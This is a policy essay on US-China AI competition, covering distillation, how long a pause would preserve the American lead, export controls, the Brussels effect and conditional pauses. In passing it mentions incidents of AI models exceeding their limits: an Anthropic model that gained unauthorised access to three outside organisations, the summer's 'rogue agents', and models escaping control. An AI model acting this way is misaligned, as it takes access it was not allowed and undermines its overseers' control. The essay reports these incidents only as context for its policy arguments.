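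Analysts use different methods to measure the time by which Chinese models trail American ones. Because companies release models at irregular intervals, the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two leading models. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can count from the release of the leading model just above the follower or the one just below, or can fit smooth lines to both countries' results. Counting from the model above gives a shorter gap than counting from the one below. Raschka counts from the first model that scored at least as well as the follower, while CAISI fits smooth lines.

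The gap also grows with each day that passes without a stronger open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Its weights came out about 100 days after those of Kimi K3. If the next release takes as long, the gap will grow from 64 days to 164 before it falls, and will average 114 days. That is close to Epoch AI's average of four months, so these two estimates disagree less than they seem to.

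A single launch can therefore be misleading. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that when Moonshot first offered the model to customers in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, by 58 points to 55. Six weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka avoids using this index for comparisons over time because its tests change between versions, and such a change may account for part of the jump.

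### Two kinds of follower

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops for six months. If Chinese developers advance at the same speed regardless, each month of the pause shortens the American lead by a month, and China catches up when the pause ends.

Now suppose that part of China's progress comes from the United States, through distillation, published papers and people who have worked in American laboratories. If a share d of their progress depends on new American advances, and they lose that share as soon as the pause begins, they advance at 1 − d of their usual speed. After a pause of P months, a lead of L months has shrunk to

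L − (1 − d)P

If the United States has a six-month lead and pauses for six months, it keeps 1.8 months of that lead if d is 30% and 3.6 months if d is 60%.

But the formula overstates how much of its lead the leader would keep. When the pause begins, a follower six months behind still has six months of American advances to copy, and it can keep distilling released models and reading published papers until it has used them up. At the opposite extreme, the follower copies at full strength until it catches up, and the pause eliminates the whole lead, however much the follower depends on copying.

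A middle assumption is that copying fades in proportion to the remaining gap, so that it runs at half strength once the gap has halved. If g is the gap at any moment, it then closes by (1 − d) + dg/L months per month. The lead left after six months is:

| Share of China's progress that depends on the United States | If copying stops at once | If copying fades as the gap closes | If copying continues until China is level |
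|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 30% | 1.8 months | 0.8 months | 0 months |
| 60% | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | 0 months |

China's dependence on copying the United States matters more in a longer pause. With no dependence, China catches up after six months. With 60% of its progress dependent on copying, it takes 15 months if copying stops at once and about nine if copying fades. Even if China copies at full strength until it catches up, it then pulls ahead at only 40% of its usual speed. Dependence therefore protects a leader better against a rival that wants to overtake it than against one that only wants to catch up.

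The effect of a pause also depends on whether it stops research or releases. If American companies stop research but release the models they have already trained, Chinese developers get new material to copy. If they continue research but stop releasing models, the American lead grows. *America First* points out that companies can make new capabilities public more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. A rule that slowed only releases would protect the lead but do little about dangers inside the laboratory, such as an unreleased model getting around its safeguards.

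Chinese developers could also become less dependent on America during a long pause. Anthropic cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid investing in their own supply of training data. Without the shortcut they would presumably make that investment, and after a year or so their progress might depend on America much less.

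### How much China borrows

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Anthropic says they have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions and collect its models' answers. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. These companies want governments to act against their competitors, so their complaints need independent support. Anthropic provides some by citing an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" China's laboratories depend on.

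The number of accounts doesn't show how much a Chinese model learned from them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech posted a rough estimate of where the model's abilities came from. *America First* relies on this estimate, but its author doesn't know how confident Leech is in it. An outsider's estimate for one model can't establish how much of China's progress depends on the United States.

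A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 provides better, though indirect, evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and K3 in none. Yet K3 did well on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying its models would collect few examples of hacking. A model that had learned mostly from Claude would therefore do well on general tests and poorly on hacking tests, as K3 did.

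A later model makes that explanation less convincing. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the version of K3.1 Pro trained without the company's safety cuts scored nearly three times as high as K3 had about three months earlier. Unless Moonshot found a way around Anthropic's filters or copied a less guarded model, it must have learned to teach its models these skills itself. That would suggest Chinese developers depend less on the outputs of American models than K3's weaknesses implied.

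Ideas also spread from China to the United States. *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with developing, with less compute, several techniques now central to the design of American models. If the United States stopped and China carried on, American companies could later adopt whatever Chinese researchers had published.

The history of the gap is also weak evidence that China depends on the United States. Epoch AI found that the best models had been improving almost twice as fast as before. Chinese models have not fallen further behind, so they must have sped up too. They may have done so by copying American models. But both countries have also gained from the same published research, more chips and AI tools that write code, so their progress would have sped up together even if neither copied the other.

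The evidence is strong that distillation happens, moderate that it helps a good deal, and weak for any particular value of d. The 30% and 60% in the table are only examples, and the true figure could be 10%. Amodei told ChinaTalk that copied models tend to share the mannerisms of the originals, and that he would like someone to turn this into a statistical test. Such a test could show that one model had learned from another, but it is harder to work out how well the copying model would have done alone.

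### Spending a lead

In the same interview, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Amodei described how a leading country could use its lead to make its systems safer. A country two years ahead might spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead. But with today's lead of about six months, the same pause could use up the whole lead.

A partial slowdown makes the lead last longer. Suppose the United States advances at half speed, and the share of Chinese progress that depends on America slows to half speed as well. The gap then closes by 0.5 × (1 − d) months each month, so China draws level after:

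| Lead at the start | No dependence | 30% dependence | 60% dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 23 months | 40 months |

These figures again assume that copying slows immediately. If copying did not slow until China caught up, the first column would apply regardless of how much China depends on copying.

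At today's pace of research, Amodei's compulsory wait would delay American research by one to two months a year, so a six-month lead would last three to six years if nothing else changed. But once each new model makes research ten times as fast as the last one did, the waits would use up that lead in about nine to 14 months.

A sensible government would plan to keep some of its lead. If the lead could be anywhere between three and eight months, and the government wants to be sure of keeping two, it can safely give up only one month. Measuring the lead more precisely would therefore allow a longer slowdown, even if the lead itself stayed the same.

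### Whether export controls buy time

Amodei prefers to make time for more caution by slowing China down. He told ChinaTalk that restricting chip exports gives the United States a larger buffer, which it can use to govern AI at home. Anthropic now thinks the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to American chips abroad and disrupted distillation.

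Compute figures provide a rough check on this claim. By Alexander's conversion of compute into time, a nine-to-one advantage equals a lead of 11 to 23 months, which is almost exactly Anthropic's range and far more than anyone now measures. The measured lead may be smaller because Chinese companies get around the controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The controls do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use.

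But if AI is now advancing twice as fast as when Alexander made his estimate, a ninefold compute advantage gives a lead of only about six to 11 months. The ways around the controls would then explain less of the difference, and stopping them would add less to the lead. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. If that estimate is comparable with Parrack's nine to one, the increase would add one to two months to the lead by Alexander's conversion, or half that if progress has doubled in speed. Most of the extra lead that Anthropic hopes for would have to come from stopping distillation or from advantages that compound.

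A successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the American lead before any pause, but it would also reduce how much the pause slowed China. Chinese developers who could no longer copy American models would lose less when American companies stopped making new ones. A government that counts on the longer lead should not also assume that 30% or 60% of Chinese progress would disappear during the pause.

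Chips can also help because a pause in research need not stop companies from building data centres. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If America's total compute doubled during a nine-month pause while export controls held China's growth to 50%, the American advantage would rise by a third. That is worth a month and a half to three months of lead under Alexander's conversion. This supports Parrack's view that the United States has room to slow down because of its compute, but the extra chips would help research only after the pause ends.

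Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now by making it harder to train large models, but that over the medium to long term they push Chinese policymakers towards a self-reliant chip industry. Nvidia similarly argues that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers Huawei gains.

Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls. China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip-making. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, but those competitors' executives also complain of the shortage.

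The controls may also encourage Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, and Edelman thinks they have been forcing Chinese companies to do so. Anthropic responds that finding efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That lead would be longer than most current estimates show but shorter than Anthropic's 12 months.

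Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He doesn't think this matters much, because he expects the critical period for AI to end by 2030. If he is right, export controls can keep the United States ahead during a short slowdown in the next few years. They would work less well for the longer slowdown that Lifland wants, which would last many years and give China time to build the chips it can't buy.

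Amodei also worries less about rented chips than about exported ones. The United States can cut off a Chinese company's access to a rented data centre at once, but it can't take back a chip that is already in China. A government planning a pause would therefore do better to allow some renting, which it could end when the pause began, than to allow sales.

### The case against slowing first

An American pause would be public, but Chinese companies might not disclose the progress they made during it. One could train a much stronger model and use it privately for months while American officials judged the gap from older releases. The officials might discover their mistake only when it was too late to recover.

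Estimates of China's lag can change quickly, as they did in the summer of 2026. In the spring, CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Washington had begun a six-month pause in late April, it would have expected to finish with two months of lead. By late July, halfway through the pause, American developers would have been three months behind where they actually were, and on that measure nearly the whole lead would have gone. K3 remained far behind at hacking, however, so a government planning a pause would have had to decide which measure to believe.

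If the lead is three months, a six-month pause would put the United States three months behind a follower that kept advancing at its usual speed. Even if 30% of the follower's progress depended on copying the United States, and we generously assume that copying would stop at once, the United States would end up more than a month behind.

A pause could also drive away investors, and the United States could then lose some of the compute advantage that is supposed to let it pause without falling behind. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global, and many of them presumably expect better models in return. Edelman warns that many announced data centres are not yet on the way to completion, partly because they still depend on financing.

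Researchers might also leave the United States, and they wouldn't have to go to China. About 18% of the computing power installed since 2022 is outside both countries, so a laboratory that could not run an experiment in California might run it somewhere else. A law that also covered American companies' work abroad would make this harder, though it would not stop their staff from joining foreign companies. Nobody has good evidence on how many researchers would leave. A delay of two or three months seems unlikely to make many people emigrate, but a pause with no end date might.

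A slowdown could also cause losses that can't be measured in months. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can also win by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in these models. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and Leavy says developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI. Amodei's plan would make it harder for American companies to compete, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. Downloads are a poor count of users, and companies could still publish existing models during a pause in research. But a business that has built its products around Qwen may not switch back when the pause ends.

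A country might also need far longer to regain a lead than it took to lose it. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and use better models to help build the next ones. The United States might regain the lead this way if it kept its advantage in chips. But if China moved ahead just as AI systems took over most of the research, its better models could widen the gap faster than American chips could close it. American companies could try to copy Chinese methods in turn, but that would be harder if China's best models were no longer open.

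These objections are strong against a complete six-month stop when the lead may be only three months, but much weaker against a wait that now causes a month or two of delay a year, particularly if the government can end it early. Congress could suspend the wait whenever a Chinese model came within two months of the American frontier, but it would have to specify exactly how to measure that gap. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, so the wait would have stayed in force. But it was 52 days behind on October 23, when Moonshot first sold access to it, so using that date would have suspended the wait.

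## How one country's safety rules spread to others

A country's safety rules can spread abroad even if its rival's government doesn't decide to follow them, a possibility the calculations so far have mostly left out. A foreign company may find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than two, and a foreign laboratory may adopt a published safety method because it works. In the accounting rule, either would raise r, the degree to which rivals follow, and so strengthen the case for acting first.

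### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), explained how the European Union regulates markets far beyond its borders without a treaty. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she gave five conditions that a government must meet to do this:

1. Its market is too large for global companies to give up.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and institutions to write good rules and enforce them.
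3. It chooses strict standards.
4. Its rules bind something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it too costly or awkward to make a different product for each market, so they follow the strictest rule everywhere.

Bradford thinks the fifth condition explains the most. Sometimes the law makes it impossible to treat markets differently, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technology or the savings from large-scale production. A company may also worry that treating other customers worse than Europeans will hurt its reputation.

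Bradford calls it a de facto effect when companies choose to apply a European rule worldwide, and a de jure effect when other governments copy the rule into their own law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as the clearest example of both. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted its privacy rules to keep their access to Europe, and the paper puts the law's reach at 120 countries or more.

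Voluntary compliance often encourages other countries to adopt the strict rule as law, because companies that already follow it worldwide have a reason to lobby for their local competitors to face it too. But voluntary compliance is less secure than a foreign law, because a company can drop a worldwide policy when it becomes expensive, while the law stays in force until somebody repeals it.

### The forecast for the AI Act

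*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory to a draft of the EU's AI Act. In its model, a company first decides whether Europe is still worth serving under the new rules. If so, it compares the cost of keeping two versions of its product with the cost of selling the European version everywhere.

They expected some parts of the Act to spread both ways. They thought a de facto effect was most likely for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The whole high-risk category made up an estimated 5–15% of the European AI market. They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like chatbots, because the draft did not yet set specific duties for them. Among governments, they thought Europe's close trading partners were particularly likely to copy the rules.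 They thought China was more likely to follow than the US federal government, and that American states such as California might also do so.

Their main prediction has not been tested, because the EU postponed the rules it depends on and companies have little reason to apply a rule worldwide before it applies in Europe. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the new dates are December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

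The duties now in force are those on general-purpose models, which the forecasters could only guess at. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% would be about $2 billion.

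Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, although *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) noted that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they offer covered models in Europe, but they have to prove their compliance another way.

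Most leading American developers have therefore accepted a European safety floor, at least formally. No one has reliably measured whether it changed what they do outside Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies before the code existed, and American states soon required similar ones. If a company tests a model once for every market, that could look like the Brussels effect even if the company would have run the same test anyway.

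The EU's first investigations may produce better evidence. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Later the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the summer's incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If either company changed how it runs a laboratory in California because of these questions, that would be a de facto effect. But the companies also faced public anger and American investigations, so it would be hard to know which pressure caused the change.

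### Pressure in the other direction

The Trump administration has tried to stop European rules from spreading. It pressed allies to deregulate and threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". When the code came out that summer, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

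*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes a narrower conflict than these statements suggest. The administration attacked foreign efforts on issues such as bias and privacy, but left some room for work on cybersecurity and on keeping AI systems under control, because failures there could damage national security. Those two areas are the part of the European rules closest to a safety floor for frontier developers.

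The EU's delays also did not apply to the duties on the most advanced models. It started to enforce those while postponing rules on systems used in areas such as hiring and medicine. American pressure may have contributed to the delays, but European companies wanted relief too, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

Abiri argues that deregulation can spread like a race, in which each country removes safeguards because it fears that others will gain from removing theirs, and all of them end up less safe. He also doubts that giving up safeguards secures a lasting lead, but his evidence is a shrinking gap in benchmark percentages, which are a poor measure of a country's lead. His point about imitation is stronger. If one country's deregulation gives others a reason to deregulate, a country that adopts a safety floor at least removes that reason.

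Europe has also kept trying to get its approach into international agreements. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for a body to monitor AI safety. After the Democrats won Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. Neither effort has produced a binding rule so far.

### California's followers

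Rules have spread faster within the United States. California passed SB 53, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois then adopted a stricter law. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 does not require such audits.

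Disclosure rules are well suited to spreading this way because a company can't easily confine information to one market. Once it has published a safety policy for California, readers in New York can use it too, which weakens the case against a similar law there.

Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and transparency reports, resembled the state laws, and the White House has asked frontier developers to hire outside auditors a year before Illinois will require them. But these similarities don't prove that the federal government copied the states. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that governments may adopt similar rules because they face the same problem, and the summer's rogue agents were a problem for all of them at once.

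The spread of safety rules can also be reversed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. The ban would have stopped the spread among states before SB 53 was enacted. No foreign legislature has such power over the EU. US states also share a language, a legal tradition and a set of companies, so their record is weak evidence about whether China would copy California's rules.

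### Five conditions, two kinds of rule

A safety floor meets Bradford's conditions much better than a pace limit does:

| Condition | Safety floor | Pace limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Complying usually costs less than leaving | Leaving may cost less than slowing down |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials can use tests that exist, but need more staff | Officials must know what happens inside foreign laboratories |
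| Strict standards | Met if other countries require less | Met easily, since few countries limit pace |
| Targets that can't move | Customers stay put | Training runs and researchers can move |
| Products too costly to split | One test can serve every market | Release dates are easy to split, training is not |

If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from Europe, they would be worth about $13 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. That is far more than the company would spend on testing or audits, so it would comply with a safety floor to keep selling there. But if Europe let companies sell there only after they had stopped training new models for six months, Anthropic could give up the $13 billion and keep developing. Leaving would be the better choice if it expected the delay to cost it more than a quarter of its sales elsewhere over the year. A loss that large is plausible because the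 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company would lose less by staying if its competitors also stayed, because they would all stop together. But each would gain by leaving while the others waited, so the European rule would create the same problem among companies that a pause creates among countries. Abiri cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too burdensome. OpenAI stayed and later signed the code, which suggests that such threats are often bluffs, at least when the rule is a floor.

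Limited enforcement capacity is a weakness even for safety floors. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If five developers each released three models a year, the unit would have fewer than two and a half people for each model. Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the most demanding European duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check figures such as the compute companies use, which a pace limit would also depend on.

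The last condition affects training rules and release rules differently. A developer can't train a model slowly for Europe and quickly for America, because there is only one training run, but it can easily release the finished model later in Europe. On the earlier assumption that a new model raises Anthropic's sales by 5%, or about $9 million a day, a 90-day worldwide wait would cost the company about $820 million. A wait only in Europe would cost about $165 million if Europe were a fifth of its market. Software to block European customers is very unlikely to cost more than the difference of about $655 million, so the company would save money by delaying only in Europe.

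A European rule about release dates would therefore mostly delay access for European users, while the laboratory kept working at the same speed. A company couldn't follow a rule about training in only one market, so it would have to choose between slowing down everywhere and leaving Europe.

### Behind the laboratory door

Market access gives a government the most power over products on sale, but much of the danger described earlier arises before a product exists. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes what Euronews called the first test of the limits of the EU's AI rules. After finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, the AI Office asked about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents.

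The Commission's strongest penalty has the same limitation. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a model away from European customers, but it wouldn't stop an American company from using that model to build the next one.

A government could get around this by making the right to sell depend on how a company behaves internally. It could require anyone selling AI in Europe to keep unreleased models in secure test environments and report any escape, wherever it happened. This would still be a safety floor, and a company couldn't easily run a secure laboratory for Europe and a careless one for everyone else. A government could limit training by the same legal method, but the company would again have a reason to leave.

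The AI Act excludes systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Similar exclusions recur in the laws that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers. A safety floor that spreads through trade therefore does little about the uses of AI that the United States and China fear most from each other.

### Chinese developers and open weights

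Chinese developers have responded less to Europe's market than American ones have. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that about 190 organisations, even Meta, signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. The only Chinese-owned signatory the article names is the computer maker Lenovo.

Chinese developers have plenty of European customers. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing products from design onwards, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. Zhang thinks the American government helped the Chinese developers in June by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its best models, because European companies learned that they could lose a foreign supplier overnight. These companies can run an open-weight model on their own machines, whatever the American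 government decides.

That independence also weakens Brussels, because a government uses market access by threatening a company's sales, and a developer that gives its model away has fewer sales to lose. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover is small for a developer with little revenue, although the €15 million maximum still gives the law some force. The Commission can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but it can't retrieve the copies that companies have already downloaded. The Act still applies to a model with systemic risk when its weights are published, so the difficulty is mainly enforcement.

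Chinese developers may also worry about their own government. Zhang suggests that if they sign European codes and expand in Europe, Beijing could respond by restricting the export of frontier weights. China might then be the stricter market they have to satisfy.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes regulating the companies that distribute open-weight models. The United States could bar cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting a foreign model until it passed an American safety certification. This would add some of the protection against foreign developers that a purely domestic safety floor lacks. It could also give Moonshot a reason to test its models before release, because it would lose users if the main American platforms didn't host them.

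There are many such users. MacCarthy cites an analyst who found that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A certification rule would therefore have some influence, and a complete ban would hurt many American companies. But the Center for American Progress notes that the government's unpublished testing framework currently exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

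Certification at the host has limits. A determined user could download the model from a site abroad, and anyone could remove its safeguards after certification. The rule would work best against careless developers and ordinary users, who probably account for most use but not most of the danger. It would do nothing about models that Chinese companies keep closed, and MacCarthy thinks China is moving towards closing its most capable ones.

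### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues want to go further and make trade depend on how the exporting country regulates AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving each state to supervise its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export AI chips and models to those states.

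Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how each country oversees air safety and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break the rules.

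Certification has an advantage over the ordinary Brussels effect because it can cover training. Under the scheme Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would have to license the development of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in current debates, and they expect regulators to adjust it. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed company. Inspectors would then have legal access to the steps that a product test misses.

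Certification could also make enforcement easier. Each country would usually rather let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and a government would have to act to prevent it. They admit that this version would need more political will to launch, and that if one important market left, others could follow.

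Whether a club of countries with shared safety rules grows depends largely on who joins first. Suppose a country earns 10 points a year from exporting AI products and certification would cost it 2. It gains from joining once the members buy more than a fifth of those exports. Each new member then makes it more expensive for others to stay out. A club of small countries might never buy a large enough share, while one that included the United States or the EU could do so immediately for many exporters.

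Spreading safety rules between America and China would be hard, because a ban limited to AI models would give either country little power over the other. American AI companies officially don't serve Chinese users, so China can't threaten to shut them out of its market. Chinese developers distribute many of their models in America for free. A ban on all goods made with uncertified AI would be far more powerful, since it might cover Chinese cars and phones, but customs officers would struggle to tell which AI system had helped to design a car. Such a ban would also resemble a general trade war.

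Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Their plan leaves most contact with companies to domestic regulators, because some governments might use inspections to look for a rival's secrets. It covers only civilian AI. The plan could support a safety floor among countries that already want one, but it could support a pace limit only if the members agreed on the limit. They would then already have most of the reciprocity that supporters of waiting ask for.

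### Giving safety research away

A country can also share the knowledge that makes a safety floor possible. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to declare that research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on controlling models should be public. It would like both countries to publish this research, but says the United States might want to share some safety practices even if China shares nothing.

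If an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm Americans, then an American laboratory that keeps a good control method secret increases the danger to its own country. This reverses the usual argument for protecting a lead. If the laboratory published the method, a Chinese developer might build it into an open-weight model, which would benefit everyone who used the model. In the accounting rule, the United States would then gain some of S, the safety that comes from rivals following, without waiting for the Chinese government to act.

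This could go wrong in two ways. First, a method for controlling a model can also make it more useful. Companies trained early chatbots with human feedback partly to make them safer, but the training also made them much better products. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Second, working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it, so he is more careful about such tests.

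Rivals might also ignore the research. A developer in a hurry will readily adopt a safety method that has no drawbacks, but may reject one that slows training or makes the model refuse useful work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that making a technology safer can also encourage people to deploy more of it. These objections apply less to methods that stop a model from escaping its developer's control, because no company or government benefits from losing control of its own system.

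I would not count published research as a restriction that spreads.

Nobody has to adopt a published safety method, and it can't slow a rival down, but it can make it possible for developers to meet a requirement that they currently can't. If somebody invented and published a reliable way to prove that a model was under control, a law requiring that proof would change from an indefinite pause into a safety floor, in China as well as in America.

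### Similar floors without a treaty

The United States and China could also end up with similar safety floors because each wants one for itself. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own developers for its own security, whatever the other did. He doubts that the two can now agree on binding rules with real force, and treats such an agreement as a bonus.

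Talks would still help. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan wants them to use it to share testing methods and news of emerging threats. Without such information, each side's leaders will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. An American official can't take a Chinese promise on trust, but can often tell from a technical conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan would keep export controls out of these talks because he thinks a government that offers safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

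There are some signs that this could work, since China has borrowed from foreign law before. Siegmann and Anderljung point to its rules on chemicals and hazardous substances, and to a 2021 privacy law that gives people GDPR-like protections against companies. That law does not place comparable limits on the state, so Beijing might copy a duty to test models and still refuse any outside check on its own use of them.

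American safety floors may also remove a Chinese objection. Before the talks planned for September, the state broadcaster CCTV asked in a post why Washington wanted China to restrict models and disclose risks before investigating its own companies and subjecting them to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening, and cites the Illinois audit law. The post doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and Beijing could find another objection, but a country that already audits its own developers is in a better position to ask other countries to do the same.

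Officials seem to find safety floors easier to discuss than pauses. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Days earlier, he had previewed talks that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Each government would want those guardrails even if the other had none.

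Two governments can each pass safety rules of that kind without consulting each other. Acting separately works less well for a pause in AI development that is worth having only if the other side joins. Two governments that both wanted a joint pause could still let AI development continue if they decided separately.

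## Pauses that take effect only if rivals join

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop or slow AI development that takes effect only when named rivals make the same commitment. It lets a government that wants a joint pause commit to one without pausing alone. Anthropic proposed something similar for companies in June 2026, three months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the plan as one in which well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time and check on one another. Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

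### Joining without the risk of stopping alone

In the earlier payoff tables, with a 20% chance that a builder loses control of superintelligence, a country that slowed while its rival raced got −26 points, two racing countries got −18 each, and two that slowed got 0 each. Suppose each government can sign a pause that binds it only if the other signs too. If both sign, each gets 0. If only one signs, the pause doesn't take effect, both keep racing, and each gets the −18 it would have got anyway. Neither can end up with −26, so a government loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts the other.

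Signing is also the better choice at a 5% risk, but the payoffs then form a prisoner's dilemma, so each country has a reason to cheat once the pause begins. At a 20% risk, they form a stag hunt, in which neither country gains by cheating an honest partner. Requiring rivals to join before a pause takes effect makes it safe to join, but governments still need a reason to comply afterward.

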